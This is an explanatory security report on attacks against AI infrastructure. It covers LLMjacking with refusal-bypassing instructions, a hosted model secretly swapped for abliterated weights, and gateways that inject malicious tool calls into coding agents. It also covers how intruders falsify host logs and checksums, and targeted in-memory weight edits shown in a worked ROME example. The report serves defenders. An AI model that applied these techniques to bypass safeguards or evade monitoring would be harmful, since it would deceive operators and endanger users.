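In August 2026 attackers began exploiting a flaw in MLflow, an open-source program that companies use to manage models from development to deployment. The flaw let a stranger make an MLflow server send a web request to an address that only the server could reach, and read the reply. On a rented cloud machine, one such address supplies temporary credentials for the machine's cloud account. MLflow checked the address it was given, but according to the flaw's official record, MITRE's *MLflow* (2026), it did not check where that address redirected it.

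MITRE, which runs the CVE numbering system, published its record of the MLflow flaw on 17 August. *U.S. CISA adds an MLflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* (Paganini, 2026) quotes the security company watchTowr, whose honeypots recorded attempts to exploit it within hours. Two days later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use. MLflow's developers fixed it in version 3.15.0.

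SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* reports that attackers stole credentials and other secrets, but doesn't mention altered models. MITRE's record likewise rates the flaw's effect on confidentiality as high and on integrity as low. That rating doesn't include what a thief might do later with the credentials. If the MLflow server's account can write to the storage that holds a company's models, the thief can replace a model file remotely, without breaking into the inference server. The inference server will load the new file the next time it starts, unless it checks the file's signature first.

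Two months later, Symantec reported an attack on models themselves. Its researchers had set up a honeypot that imitated an unprotected AI service, and in the summer of 2026 someone sent it the full instructions for an AI agent. Poireault (2026) explains in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* that the agent looks for exposed models and uses them to plan further break-ins. It could take up to 100,000 actions without human approval, using about 74 tools for tasks such as scanning the internet and stealing databases. Security researchers call this use of someone else's model LLMjacking. The owner pays for the computing, and the attacker doesn't need an account that a provider could close.

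The honeypot did not run the attacker's tools, so the capture shows what the operators intended but not that they harmed anyone. Other people were also searching for open models. Markovic (2026) reports in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* that the honeypot received more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were attempts to find models, try stolen keys or read exposed settings files.

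Someone who hijacks a model needs it to keep working, so they have little reason to damage the weights. The model's safety refusals are an obstacle, however. According to Markovic, the operators tried to get past them by adding instructions to their requests, such as telling the model that reading files full of passwords was ordinary development work. Those instructions affect only the attacker's own requests, so the owner's other users would get the same answers as before, perhaps more slowly.

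Other honeypots recorded similar behaviour. Zenity Labs' *Bring your own agent* describes three operators who used its decoy models between March and May 2026. Two were running automated security-testing tools, and the third had given a coding agent a persona designed to suppress refusals. In *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, Gund and Maniath (2026) of Microsoft describe credential theft and mining on exposed AI systems, including the gateway LiteLLM.

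A few attackers have also tried the functions that manage models. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* reports that decoys run by the same laboratory recorded people probing Ollama's model downloader over three weeks in spring 2026. They were trying to make the server contact other addresses, much as in the MLflow attacks, not to replace a model. But an attacker who wanted to bring in a different model would use the same downloader.

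### The Prime Intellect swap

Prime Intellect, which sells access to open models over the internet, disclosed on 19 November 2026 that an unauthorised party had replaced the model behind its DeepSeek V4.1 Flash service (Faisal, 2026, *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours*). The substitute ran from 01:24 UTC on 8 November to 06:35 UTC on 10 November.

The substitute used publicly available weights that somebody had modified to reduce or remove refusals, a process known as abliteration. It refused almost nothing in safety tests. The chat template, tokenizer and serving configuration were unchanged, so checking those files alone would not have revealed the swap. Prime Intellect also ran the modified weights on two capability benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and the scores did not change.

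A customer who tested the service only with hard questions would therefore have found nothing wrong. Sending a few requests that the original model reliably refused would have exposed the swap, as would comparing the checksum of the loaded weights with that of the original. A list of model loads might also have been enough, because the server must load new weights to run them.

The motive may have been the same as in LLMjacking. A model without refusals would provide what Symantec's attackers tried to get with carefully worded instructions, and Prime Intellect would pay for the GPUs. This is a guess, and someone who wanted to harm the company's customers or embarrass the company could have made the same swap.

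### Rare, or rarely noticed

There is only one confirmed case of tampering with served models, despite the number of exposed servers and the attacks on them. Such tampering could be rare, or operators could be failing to notice it.

The best evidence that such tampering is rare comes from cases where investigators could see what the attackers were trying to do. Oligo had the ShadowRay group's programs and the job history of compromised clusters, and Symantec had the hijacking agent's complete instructions. In both cases the attackers wanted computing power and passwords. Attackers can make money by running a miner on any machine, but they earn nothing from a false answer about ibuprofen unless they have a reason to mislead that hospital's patients.

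But this evidence comes from attackers who will take any machine they can find. An attacker targeting a particular victim would have no reason to touch a honeypot, which has no real users to deceive. That attacker would also be harder to notice, because a changed answer uses no more computing than a correct one, while mining slows a machine down and adds to the electricity bill. Even the miners may have operated for more than a year before Oligo found the second campaign. Capability tests would not have exposed Prime Intellect's substitute, which scored the same as the original.

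Reconnaissance doesn't settle the question either. *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems*, a newsletter article, describes about 80,000 requests from someone mapping exposed language models. It concludes that the sender was building a list of targets, probably for financial crime. That list would be equally useful to someone who wanted to change the models' answers.

Tampering is probably rare among criminals who attack at random, since they have easier ways to make money. The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that it is rare among attackers who choose their victims, because tampering would produce few of the signs that expose a cryptocurrency miner. To tell whether their own models have changed, operators need records designed to show it.

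### Monitoring the host

The first step is to restrict management functions to an internal network and require a login for them. The hospital's software needs to send questions to the inference server, but it doesn't need to load models, change settings or submit jobs. For Ollama, Tenable recommends accepting connections only from the same machine or putting the interface behind a separate program that checks passwords. Lumelsky and Elbaz point Ray users to a free tool that checks whether a cluster is accidentally open. An operator can also test this by trying to connect from outside the company's network.

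Permission to read models should be separate from permission to replace them. An inference server has to read the model file to load it, but it does not need to write to the storage that holds it. Staff can publish new versions from a different account used only for releases. A thief with the server's credentials could then copy the model but not replace the stored version, as happened when Unit 42's researchers obtained a read-only account on Vertex AI. This protects only the stored file, because an intruder inside the server could still change the answers or the loaded weights.

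The server should log every model load and settings change, recording the time, the account that made the change, the model's name, its source folder and the checksum of the files loaded. If the hospital releases new versions only on weekday mornings, an entry showing that the server loaded unfamiliar weights from a new folder at 01:24 on a Sunday should trigger an alert within minutes. With such an alert, an operator in Prime Intellect's position could have investigated a swap before most customers were awake.

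The host should send these entries to another machine immediately, using an account that can add records but not edit or delete them, because local logs are easy to destroy. A script sent to Symantec's honeypot was designed to install mining software, hide it and erase the logs. Inference servers' ordinary request logs are worth keeping there too, because a break-in like the one Wiz described may begin with an unusual error.

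Outbound connections are a useful warning sign because an inference server mostly receives requests and replies to them, and has few reasons to start a connection itself. The operator can list the addresses the server needs, such as the model storage and the log server, then block everything else and raise an alert when the host tries to reach it. Filtering by destination matters because the ShadowRay miners used the same encrypted channel as normal web traffic. The list should leave out GitLab and GitHub unless the server needs them. These restrictions would have interrupted the 15-minute updates and the mining, but an intruder who only changes answers may never open a connection that triggers an alert.

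Ray's dashboard showed idle GPUs while the hidden miner was filling their memory. Comparing the dashboard with a reading taken outside Ray, for example from the GPU driver or the power supply, would have revealed the discrepancy.

After a confirmed break-in, the operator should rebuild the host from a known image instead of trying to clean it. The ShadowRay group installed several mechanisms that could restart its programs, so deleting one would have left the others. Before rebuilding, staff should save a copy of the disk and, if possible, the memory. The new image must include the fix for the flaw that let the intruder in. Ray has no such fix, so the operator has to block outside network access to the cluster first, or a stranger could compromise the new cluster by submitting a job.

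Rebuilding a compromised host doesn't cancel credentials stolen from it. The ShadowRay group took cloud tokens and added its own login keys to machines it controlled. The operator must replace every password and key the old host could read, and check that nobody has used them to change the stored model.

### What an intruder can still falsify

An intruder with full control of the host can control every program on it, including the ones that report on its condition. The table covers cases where the intruder has not also broken into the log server, the storage account or the network equipment.

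| Evidence | Can the intruder falsify it? |
|---|---|
| Checksum reported by the host | Yes. The host can send the expected value without reading the file |
| Logs stored on the host | Yes, including entries from before the break-in |
| Log entries already stored elsewhere | No, but later entries from the same host may be false |
| GPU and processor load reported by the host | Yes |
| Traffic measured by separate network equipment | Not the amount or the destination, though encryption can hide the contents |
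| Storage provider's record of who replaced a file | No |
| Answers to test questions | Yes, if the intruder can recognise the questions and send them to the original model |

The intruder can also stop the host from sending logs. Each host should therefore send a short message every minute or so, even when nothing has happened, and the log server should raise an alert when the messages stop. An intruder who understands the system will keep sending those messages and leave out only the incriminating entries. The last trustworthy evidence may then be from the moment of the break-in, such as an unexplained error or a login from a new address, and staff will find it only if they have kept the older records.

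A defender who no longer trusts the host can attach a copy of its disk to a clean machine and compute the checksum there, where the intruder's software isn't running and can't supply a false result. A changed file proves tampering, but the intruder may have tampered with the running server even if the file is unchanged.

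## Gateways that read and rewrite AI traffic

A gateway operator can change a model's answers without touching the provider's servers. An investigator who later examined those servers would find unaltered files and memory, and accurate logs.

The customer's encrypted connection ends at the gateway, which opens a second one to the provider. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the whole exchange, including any files or passwords it contains, exists as plain text inside the gateway. Stronger encryption on either connection would not prevent this, because the gateway is supposed to decrypt both.

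Some rewriting is legitimate. OpenRouter's *Router Metadata* describes a report, available to customers who ask for it, that lists the plugins that changed a request or response, for example to compress a long prompt or apply safety rules. A difference between what the provider sent and what the customer received is therefore not proof of an attack.

### Why tool calls matter more than prose

Besides text, an AI agent's answer can contain a tool call, which is an instruction in a fixed format that the agent's software carries out. The call names a tool, such as one that runs commands or edits files, and supplies the inputs. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rewriting the Response Path* that the agent's next action depends on the tool call, not on the text around it.

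Altered prose, such as a false answer about ibuprofen, can do serious harm, but the reader may doubt it or ask a pharmacist. Tool calls often run without anyone reading them, because many developers let their coding agents act without asking for approval. The commands run with the developer's own access to files, passwords and company systems.

Suppose a programmer at the hospital asks a coding agent to show appointments in each patient's time zone. The provider's model replies that it will install a date library and run the tests, and adds a tool call to install a package named "clinicdates". The gateway changes the name to "clinicdate", a package that an attacker has already published, and leaves the rest of the reply unchanged. (Both package names are invented.) The tool call is still valid, so the agent's software installs the attacker's package. That package does everything the real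 one does, so the tests pass, but it also sends the programmer's passwords to the attacker.

The provider's records show "clinicdates" and the programmer's machine shows "clinicdate". Neither record looks wrong by itself, so someone would have to compare them to find the change. The package also stays on the machine after the session ends, even if the programmer switches to an honest gateway.

Luo and colleagues tested a version that is harder to spot, in which the gateway alters the code the model writes. On real bug fixes for Django, a popular web framework, the altered fix passed the public tests but failed a hidden security test in 69.0 percent of cases. On a larger set of programming exercises, 99.7 percent of the solutions that passed the public tests contained the planted weakness. The gateway also had the same model rewrite the surrounding explanation, so an auditor looking for a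 change in style would not have found one.

### How many gateways tamper

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 gateways, which they call routers. They bought access to 28 from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify stores, and collected the other 400, which were free, from public online communities.

*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes the method in detail. The researchers registered with each gateway, ran a coding agent through it in an isolated environment and executed every tool call that came back. They watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and new processes. They counted a gateway as injecting malicious code only if it turned a tool call into an attacker's command or package. They also sent canary credentials through the gateways, which are working passwords that nobody has a legitimate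 reason to use, so any use of them shows that someone stole them.

| Behaviour | Paid gateways (28) | Free gateways (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted Amazon cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

The two gateways in the second row are also among the eight above them. One began tampering only after 50 requests. The other altered tool calls only when the agent was running without approval on a project written in Rust or Go. A customer who tested either with a few questions would have concluded that it was safe. Other gateways may have tampered only under conditions that the researchers never met, so the count of nine is a minimum. The count of gateways that stole credentials is also a minimum, since a gateway can copy a password and not use it until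 much later.

About 2 percent of the gateways altered tool calls, but that figure doesn't describe the whole market. According to Crosley, most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and two open-source programs accounted for most of the free gateways. The study left out enterprise and invitation-only services, so it gives no rate for large commercial gateways or for those that companies run themselves. The paid group also had only 28 gateways. Even if they had been a random sample, finding one bad gateway would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 18 percent, so the study can't show whether paid gateways are safer.

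A customer can also reach a bad gateway through an honest one. Crosley repeats the researchers' example of a developer who buys access from a reseller on Taobao. The reseller uses accounts from a larger aggregator, which sends its traffic through OpenRouter to the company that runs the model. The developer chose only the reseller, but each intermediary can read and change everything that passes through it.

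Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured decoy gateways, and other people's services began routing AI traffic through them. About two billion tokens passed through the decoys, along with 99 credentials from 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already running commands without asking for approval. The researchers could have altered a command in any of those 401 sessions, and the users had no way to see that the decoys were there.

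### What coding agents do with an altered response

Liu and colleagues also built a test gateway and confirmed that altered tool calls reached four agents in a valid form almost every time. They did not measure whether the agents then carried out the calls. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, July 2026) did measure this.

The researchers took three bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software problems, and recorded the model's responses during normal work. They then replayed the recordings through a gateway that inserted one malicious tool call at a random point. Because the other responses stayed the same, any difference in behaviour came from the insertion. They wrote 400 malicious calls by hand, 100 each for running hostile code, writing faulty code, stealing private data and installing bad packages.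 Trying each call on each task gave 1,200 runs per configuration.

The gateway replaced the response with the malicious call, added the call to the real response, rewrote the explanation to match the call, or regenerated the whole response so that no edit was visible. None of the four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) blocked any malicious calls.

More restrictive settings did not help. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to be read-only, but it enforces this through instructions to the model. The gateway inserted its call after the model had answered, so those instructions could not block the call. Some agents have an automatic reviewer, but the review requests went through the same gateway, which could tamper with them too.

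Fu and colleagues left out the Claude Code mode that repeatedly asks a person for approval, so the result doesn't show how often an attentive programmer would refuse. Three tasks are also too few to establish a general rate. But none of these agents checks whether a tool call came from the model, so the weakness doesn't depend on the task.

The malicious calls had little effect on how often Claude Code completed its tasks. Its completion rate fell by 0.91 to 7.28 percentage points across the four models it ran on. A programmer who judged the agent by whether it fixed the bug would probably not notice the tampering.

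### The attacks on LiteLLM

A company can avoid unknown operators by running its own gateway, often with the open-source program LiteLLM. An intruder who breaks into that gateway gets the same access a dishonest operator would have.

Gund and Maniath describe one such break-in. The intruders probably got in by combining two published flaws in a gateway that was open to the internet. One flaw, CVE-2026-42271, let a logged-in user run commands, and the other, CVE-2026-48710, could weaken the login check. The intruders copied the company's keys for model providers, the gateway's master key and its database password. They took model settings from the database, along with the keys that the gateway had issued to its users. They also mined cryptocurrency, removed other criminals' miners and added a login key so they could return.

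Gund and Maniath don't report that anyone read or rewrote the AI traffic, although the intruders' position would probably have allowed both. The intruders controlled the process that handled every prompt and answer in plain text, so they could have saved conversations or altered tool calls for every developer who used the gateway. With permission to edit the database, they could also have changed a model's address and sent its traffic to their own server. A thief can use the stolen provider keys to run up a bill, but not to see or change what other customers receive.

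Intruders came closer to interception in another case from the same investigation. They broke into RAGFlow, a program that lets language models search a company's documents, and changed its code to send them every provider key a user entered. They installed no miner, and the application kept working. They took only keys and details of the model settings, but someone who can change an application this way could probably copy or alter prompts too. A checksum of the application's files would have revealed the change.

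Attackers in other LiteLLM incidents also seem to have been after money and passwords. Expert Insights' *Amazon Bedrock AI Gateway Compromised By Cryptomining Malware* (2026) reported that the security company Darktrace caught a gateway mining cryptocurrency in June. In September, eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) described sustained attacks on Wiz's LiteLLM decoys over 90 days.

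Attackers have also tampered with LiteLLM before companies installed it. SiliconANGLE's *Forcepoint details TeamPCP supply chain attack* (2026) reports that a criminal group published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, that stole credentials, on the public Python package index. Both would have matched the index's own checksums, but companies that had pinned an earlier version would not have installed them.

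Operators also need to keep up with LiteLLM's security fixes. Crosley highlights CVE-2026-84377, which let any logged-in user make the gateway send its provider keys to an address the user chose. The flaw does not affect versions 1.97.0 and later, or patched releases of nine older version lines.

Microsoft's investigators recommend alerting whenever the gateway process starts a command shell, a download tool or a script. A gateway doesn't normally need any of these to route requests, and in the LiteLLM case this activity was the earliest strong sign of the break-in.

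### Direct connections, local rules and logs

The most reliable defence is to connect straight to the provider, so that no gateway handles the text. The customer then loses the single key for every model and automatic switching when a provider fails, and in some countries may lose access altogether. The hospital could connect its coding agents directly and keep the gateway for work where a changed answer would do less harm. Crosley advises developers never to use a gateway they don't control for an agent that can act without approval.

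A customer who keeps the gateway can check each tool call against a local list of approved packages and internet addresses. In the example, the agent would refuse to install "clinicdate" because only "clinicdates" is on the list. A list of addresses alone would not block "clinicdate", because both packages come from the same trusted index.

Crosley reports that such a policy blocked every malicious sample in Liu and colleagues' test, but also blocked 1.0 percent of harmless commands. The samples were all commands and installations that could be checked against a list. When the researchers simulated an attacker who knew about the policy and, for example, hosted the malicious program on an approved site, the policy blocked nothing. They also tried scoring tool calls for suspicious features, which caught 89.0 percent of simple alterations but only half of the package swaps.

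Fu and colleagues got much weaker results from a list of approved addresses and packages, because many of their malicious calls wrote or edited code without naming an address or package. They also asked four AI models to review the calls, this time over direct connections that bypassed the gateway.

| What the gateway did | Malicious calls blocked by the list | Malicious calls blocked by AI reviewers |
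|---|---|---|
| Replaced the response | 34.9% | 49.9–64.4% |
| Added a call to the response | 44.1% | 40.3–51.1% |
| Rewrote the explanation to match | 31.1% | 41.5–51.8% |
| Regenerated the whole response | 30.8% | 39.1–50.8% |

Both methods also blocked harmless calls, which made up 30 to 44 percent of the calls the list stopped and 9 to 53 percent of those the AI reviewers stopped. Developers who see that many false alarms may well turn the check off.

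A local check that cannot run must block the call, as with signature checks on model files. Crosley notes that if a customer's checking script for Claude Code crashes or times out, the agent continues with its normal permissions. In a session where commands need no approval, the unchecked command runs.

An independent log can't prevent an attack, but it helps the hospital respond afterwards. Liu and colleagues' version stores each request and response, the gateway's address and a hash of the response, in about 1.26 kilobytes per entry. If the hospital later learns that a gateway was malicious, it can see which sessions went through it and which passwords to replace. The log alone can't prove tampering, because it contains only the response that arrived. The hospital would need to compare it with the provider's copy, which a customer who bought access through a chain of resellers is unlikely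 to get.

### Responses signed by the provider

A signature from the provider would remove the need for this comparison. Liu and colleagues propose that the provider sign the model's name, the tool call and a random number supplied by the customer. The random number stops a gateway from reusing an old signed response. In the example, the signature would cover "clinicdates", and the gateway could not produce a valid signature for "clinicdate".

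An honest gateway often changes a message's layout without changing its meaning, and a signature check on the exact text would reject those messages too. To avoid this, Luo and colleagues' sign-c design has the provider convert the tool call to a standard form before signing it. A small program on the customer's machine repeats the conversion and checks the signature before the agent acts. The program also records which connections should carry signatures, so a gateway can't avoid the check by removing them. In a test on a widely used gateway program, sign-c rejected every tampered response and no honest ones, and added 0.0167 percent to the response time.

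None of the large providers appears to sign its responses. Liu and colleagues found none that did in April 2026, and Luo and colleagues reported the same in May. In October, Crosley still described signing as something providers had yet to offer. Customers can't add the signatures themselves, because the provider has to sign each response before the gateway sees it.

Signing would also leave some problems unsolved. The signature in sign-c covers only what an agent executes, so it would not by itself protect the hospital chatbot's advice about ibuprofen. It also would not stop a gateway from copying passwords out of a request. *AEX* (2026), another proposal for signed responses, states that a signature doesn't prove that an answer is true or that a particular set of weights produced it. If Prime Intellect had signed its responses, the substitute model's answers would probably have carried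 valid signatures too. *AEX* allows legitimate rewriting by having each trusted gateway sign its changes.

### A gateway inside protected hardware

In June 2026, Xie and colleagues proposed a defence that doesn't need the provider's help. Their gateway, AEGIS, handles the text inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area meant to keep even the machine's operator from reading or changing what runs there.

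The gateway has two parts. The part inside the TEE is 851 lines of code that pass requests and responses along unchanged. User accounts, billing and the choice of provider account stay outside, on the operator's ordinary system. Before sending any text, a small program on the customer's machine uses attestation to check that the TEE is running the version of the code that the customer has approved. If the check fails, the program sends nothing. The approved code also contains the list of permitted providers, so the operator can choose from the list but can't redirect the text elsewhere.

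Xie and colleagues tried altering tool calls, swapping packages, altering calls only under certain conditions, and copying secrets. All four attacks worked on an ordinary gateway and failed on AEGIS. AEGIS added a median delay of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, and the same relay outside the TEE would have added 3.7. The delay rose to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 for four megabytes. A call to a model took about a second, so most users would not notice the delay.

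Vendors already sell gateways that run in TEEs, but the timing of the check varies. Phala's *Attested Routing* describes a signed receipt that customers can fetch after a request is complete. By then, an agent that acts on a response while it is still arriving may already have run a command. Phala also warns that customers must check the signature, attestation and hashes rather than rely on the word "verified" in the receipt.

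AEGIS customers still have to trust the hardware maker, the model provider and the organisations that issue internet certificates, since a false certificate could let an impostor pose as the provider. They also depend on somebody having read the 851 lines of code carefully. To test how hard it is to find faults in the code, Xie and colleagues planted ten and asked two coding agents to look for them. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten, though a dishonest author might hide a fault better than researchers who wanted a fair test.

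The operator can still see the size and timing of each message, which may be enough to reconstruct some of the text, though not to change it. The protection also covers only one gateway, so if AEGIS passes a request to an ordinary gateway instead of directly to the model provider, that gateway's operator can read and rewrite everything.

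## Changing a model's weights in memory: the Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstration

An uncompromised gateway delivers whatever answer the model produces, including a false one caused by altered weights. On 29 October 2026 the security company Eclypsium published a demonstration, carried out with NVIDIA, in which researchers altered the weights of models that were already running. Lyngaas (2026) first reported the story for CNN in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*.

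The researchers produced two false answers on an NVIDIA computing platform. They raised a model's estimate of the chance that China will invade Taiwan, and they made a model advise a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care at once. 何 (2026) writes in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users notice nothing. That time presumably covers only the edit, since breaking into a data centre usually takes longer.

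An operator could catch the chest-pain answer with a regular test question, because doctors agree on the right advice. The Taiwan estimate is harder to check because nobody knows the true probability, so the operator could only compare it with the model's earlier estimates. A false estimate could still do harm. Haber Aktüel's *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (2026) describes a mistaken US intelligence report from the spring, prepared with the help of AI, that could have led the US Navy to stop a Chinese ship. The article doesn't mention tampering in that case, but it suggests that officials may act on a model's output.

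### The access the attacker needs

According to Haber Aktüel, the attacker must control either the server's data processing unit (DPU) or its baseboard management controller (BMC), and certain protections must be off.

A DPU is a network card with its own processor and operating system. It moves data in and out of the server so the main processor doesn't have to, and for speed it can often read and write the server's memory directly. Someone who controls the DPU can therefore change programs and data in that memory without logging in to the server.

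A BMC is a small computer inside a server that lets administrators manage the machine remotely, even when it is switched off. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware and built nine working exploits. NVIDIA warns that a compromised BMC can give an intruder lasting, hidden access to a whole fleet of machines.

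Ordinary customers and outsiders don't have this kind of access. An intelligence service, a data-centre employee or a supplier who handled the server before delivery might get it. Eclypsium names China, Russia and the United States among the states that could use the method against specific users.

But an attacker may not need to start from either component. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reports that the easiest target is the host, including its operating system and graphics drivers. An intruder who takes over an inference server, as Wiz did with Triton, already has much of the access needed.

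### What a defender would have seen

Eclypsium calls the gap between checking a model and using it an "integrity gap", as quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026). According to Eclypsium's report, a component with enough privileges can also alter adapters and system prompts in memory. None of these changes involves the file on disk.

Stojaczyk and Tinoco explain why the traditional security tools Garland mentions would miss an edit in memory. These tools monitor program actions such as opening files, starting other programs and connecting to the network, but an attacker can change weights without any of these.

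Neither 何 nor Haber Aktüel names the products that failed to detect the attack or gives the number of weights that changed. The demonstration is good evidence that a privileged attacker can make such an edit, but an operator can't use these accounts to choose between security products.

Many attackers would find a coding assistant a more useful target than a medical chatbot. Geller quotes Eclypsium's warning that a subtle change could make a model favour an unsafe package or weaken checks on security certificates. If edited weights made the model choose the malicious package "clinicdate", the provider's record would match the programmer's, unlike in the gateway example. A provider's signature on the tool call would also be valid.

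### How an edit can change one answer

Random changes to the weights would damage many answers, and staff would probably notice, so an attacker who wants to change a single answer needs a more precise method. The news accounts don't explain how Eclypsium chose which weights to change, but researchers have had a suitable method since 2022, when Meng and others introduced rank-one model editing (ROME). Stojaczyk and Tinoco describe ROME as a small, targeted correction to one matrix of weights in a middle layer of the model.

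A language model passes text through a stack of layers. In the middle layers, it represents a subject such as chest pain as a list of numbers, called a vector. The layer multiplies this vector, x, by a matrix of weights, W, and the result contains what the model associates with the subject. ROME adds the product of two further vectors to the matrix:

W' = W + uvᵀ

The layer's output for any input x then becomes:

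W'x = Wx + u(v·x)

The number v·x measures how strongly the input aligns with v. If it is zero, the output doesn't change. The attacker therefore uses v to select which subjects the edit affects, and u to set how the output changes.

Take a toy layer with two inputs and two outputs. The first output is a score for going to hospital, the second is a score for staying at home, and the model recommends whichever is higher. The attacker chooses u = (−3, 3) and v = (1, 0). With a semicolon between the rows of each matrix, the edit is:

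W = [4 1; 1 3]

uvᵀ = [−3 0; 3 0]

W' = [1 1; 4 3]

| Patient's complaint | Input x | v·x | Scores before the edit | Scores after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | (1, 0) | 1 | 4, 1: hospital | 1, 4: home |
| Sore knee | (0, 1) | 0 | 1, 3: home | 1, 3: home |
| Sore shoulder | (0.1, 1) | 0.1 | 1.4, 3.1: home | 1.1, 3.4: home |
| Chest pain and sore knee | (1, 1) | 1 | 5, 4: hospital | 2, 7: home |

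The edit reverses the advice for chest pain and leaves the advice for a sore knee unchanged. A sore shoulder overlaps slightly with chest pain, so its scores change a little, but not enough to affect the advice. A stronger overlap could change an answer that the attacker meant to leave alone. A defender who asks many questions on related subjects may therefore find signs of an edit without guessing its exact target.

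In a real model, the vectors have thousands of numbers, and the vectors for most subjects overlap a little. ROME uses statistics from ordinary text to choose a v that gives values near zero for most other subjects.

A narrow edit can still change many weights. In Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B model, a matrix of the kind that ROME edits has 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns, or about 59 million weights (0.7 percent of the model). A single edit can shift most of them slightly. A general benchmark might show no difference, as with Prime Intellect's substitute model, but a hash of the loaded weights would change.

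Mithril Security had already used ROME to make PoisonGPT, a model altered to give false information. PoisonGPT was a stored file, so an ordinary checksum would have exposed the edit.

### Stealthium's laboratory test

Stojaczyk and Tinoco reproduced this kind of attack in October 2026 on a small model with a handful of questions and answers. The model was built with PyTorch, a popular framework for AI programs. A malicious library inserted itself into PyTorch and edited the model's weights in GPU memory as the program prepared the model to answer. The model then gave a false account of the Moon landing.

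This attack only requires the operator to install a malicious package, not control of a DPU or BMC, and criminals have managed to get such packages installed several times. Stojaczyk and Tinoco cite two versions of the AI package lightning that, in April 2026, began stealing credentials as soon as a program loaded them. A package with that much access to an inference server could probably also edit the weights.

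The attack looked like ordinary inference to anyone watching the host, because the library sent the GPU extra work in the usual way, through launches (requests from the main processor to run a small program on the GPU).

Stealthium's sensor traces every launch back to the Python code that requested it. An inference server normally makes requests from the same few parts of its code, so a request from an unfamiliar library stands out. The company is also developing a way to detect changes to the weights themselves and link them to the code that made them.

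Stojaczyk and Tinoco report detecting an attack that they had built themselves. A model with a handful of answers also uses the GPU far less than a busy commercial service does, where the sensor would have many more launches to sort through. Operators should measure the sensor's false alarm rate on their own servers before relying on it.

### The dispute over the risk

Eclypsium's chief executive, Yuriy Bulygin, argues that nobody can trust an AI model without trusting the infrastructure that runs it. According to 何, an NVIDIA spokesperson replied that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this attack. NVIDIA took part in the work and did not dispute in its reply that the attack succeeded under the test conditions.

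Eclypsium and NVIDIA disagree less than they seem to, because Eclypsium's attack works only when certain protections are off, and NVIDIA assumes they are on. One of these protections is probably the input-output memory management unit (IOMMU). BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer* explains that this hardware controls which regions of memory each device can reach. If an operator has set up the IOMMU correctly, a hijacked DPU should be able to reach only the memory it needs for its normal work.

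But operators can't assume that the IOMMU is on. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), which covers a separate attack that flips bits in GPU memory, notes that the default settings in the BIOS, the firmware that starts a computer, leave it off. Eclypsium also stresses that the protections depend on how operators configure and use them. The practical risk therefore depends on how many AI servers run with the protections on, and a survey of real data centres would help more in assessing it than another demonstration.

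Even a correctly configured IOMMU would not stop every version of the attack. It restricts memory access by devices such as the DPU, but an intruder in the operating system or a malicious library uses the main processor's own access to memory. NVIDIA's confidential computing keeps the host's operator out of a protected virtual machine, but NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* states that this protection does not cover vulnerable inference code inside the machine. A malicious library that exploited such code would run inside the protected machine.

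Both sides have commercial interests. Eclypsium sells hardware and firmware checks to AI cloud providers, and Stealthium sells detection software for GPUs. NVIDIA sells the platform the researchers attacked and has announced a security platform of its own. Eclypsium had already joined NVIDIA's startup programme in December 2025 (Eclypsium, 2025).

At CNN's request, two independent hardware security experts reviewed Eclypsium's findings and judged them credible. Their judgment supports the technical claim, but it is weaker evidence about the danger to an ordinary hospital, which depends on whether anyone who controls a DPU or BMC would want to change the hospital chatbot's answers.

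### Checks on the running model

The right check depends on how the attacker reaches the weights. The table compares a malicious library, as in Stealthium's test, with a hijacked DPU that writes directly to memory.

| Check | Malicious library | Hijacked DPU |
|---|---|---|
| New checksum of the model file | Misses the edit | Misses the edit |
| Repeated hash of the loaded weights | Detects the edit, if the reference value and the checker are sound | Detects the edit, under the same conditions |
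| Tracing of GPU launches | Can detect the edit | Misses the edit |
| Read-only memory for the weights | Blocks the edit, unless the library can lift the restriction | May not block the edit |
| IOMMU | Does not block the edit | Blocks the edit, if configured correctly |
| Firmware verification | Misses the edit | Detects the hijacking only if the attacker replaced the stored firmware |

Repeated hashing covers both routes. The server computes a hash of the loaded weights when it starts and repeats the calculation at intervals, and any difference means that the weights have changed. Reading the weights takes little time if the GPU does the work. Suppose a model takes up 140 gigabytes and the GPU's memory delivers 3 terabytes per second, which is roughly the speed of recent data-centre chips:

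140 GB ÷ 3,000 GB per second ≈ 0.047 seconds

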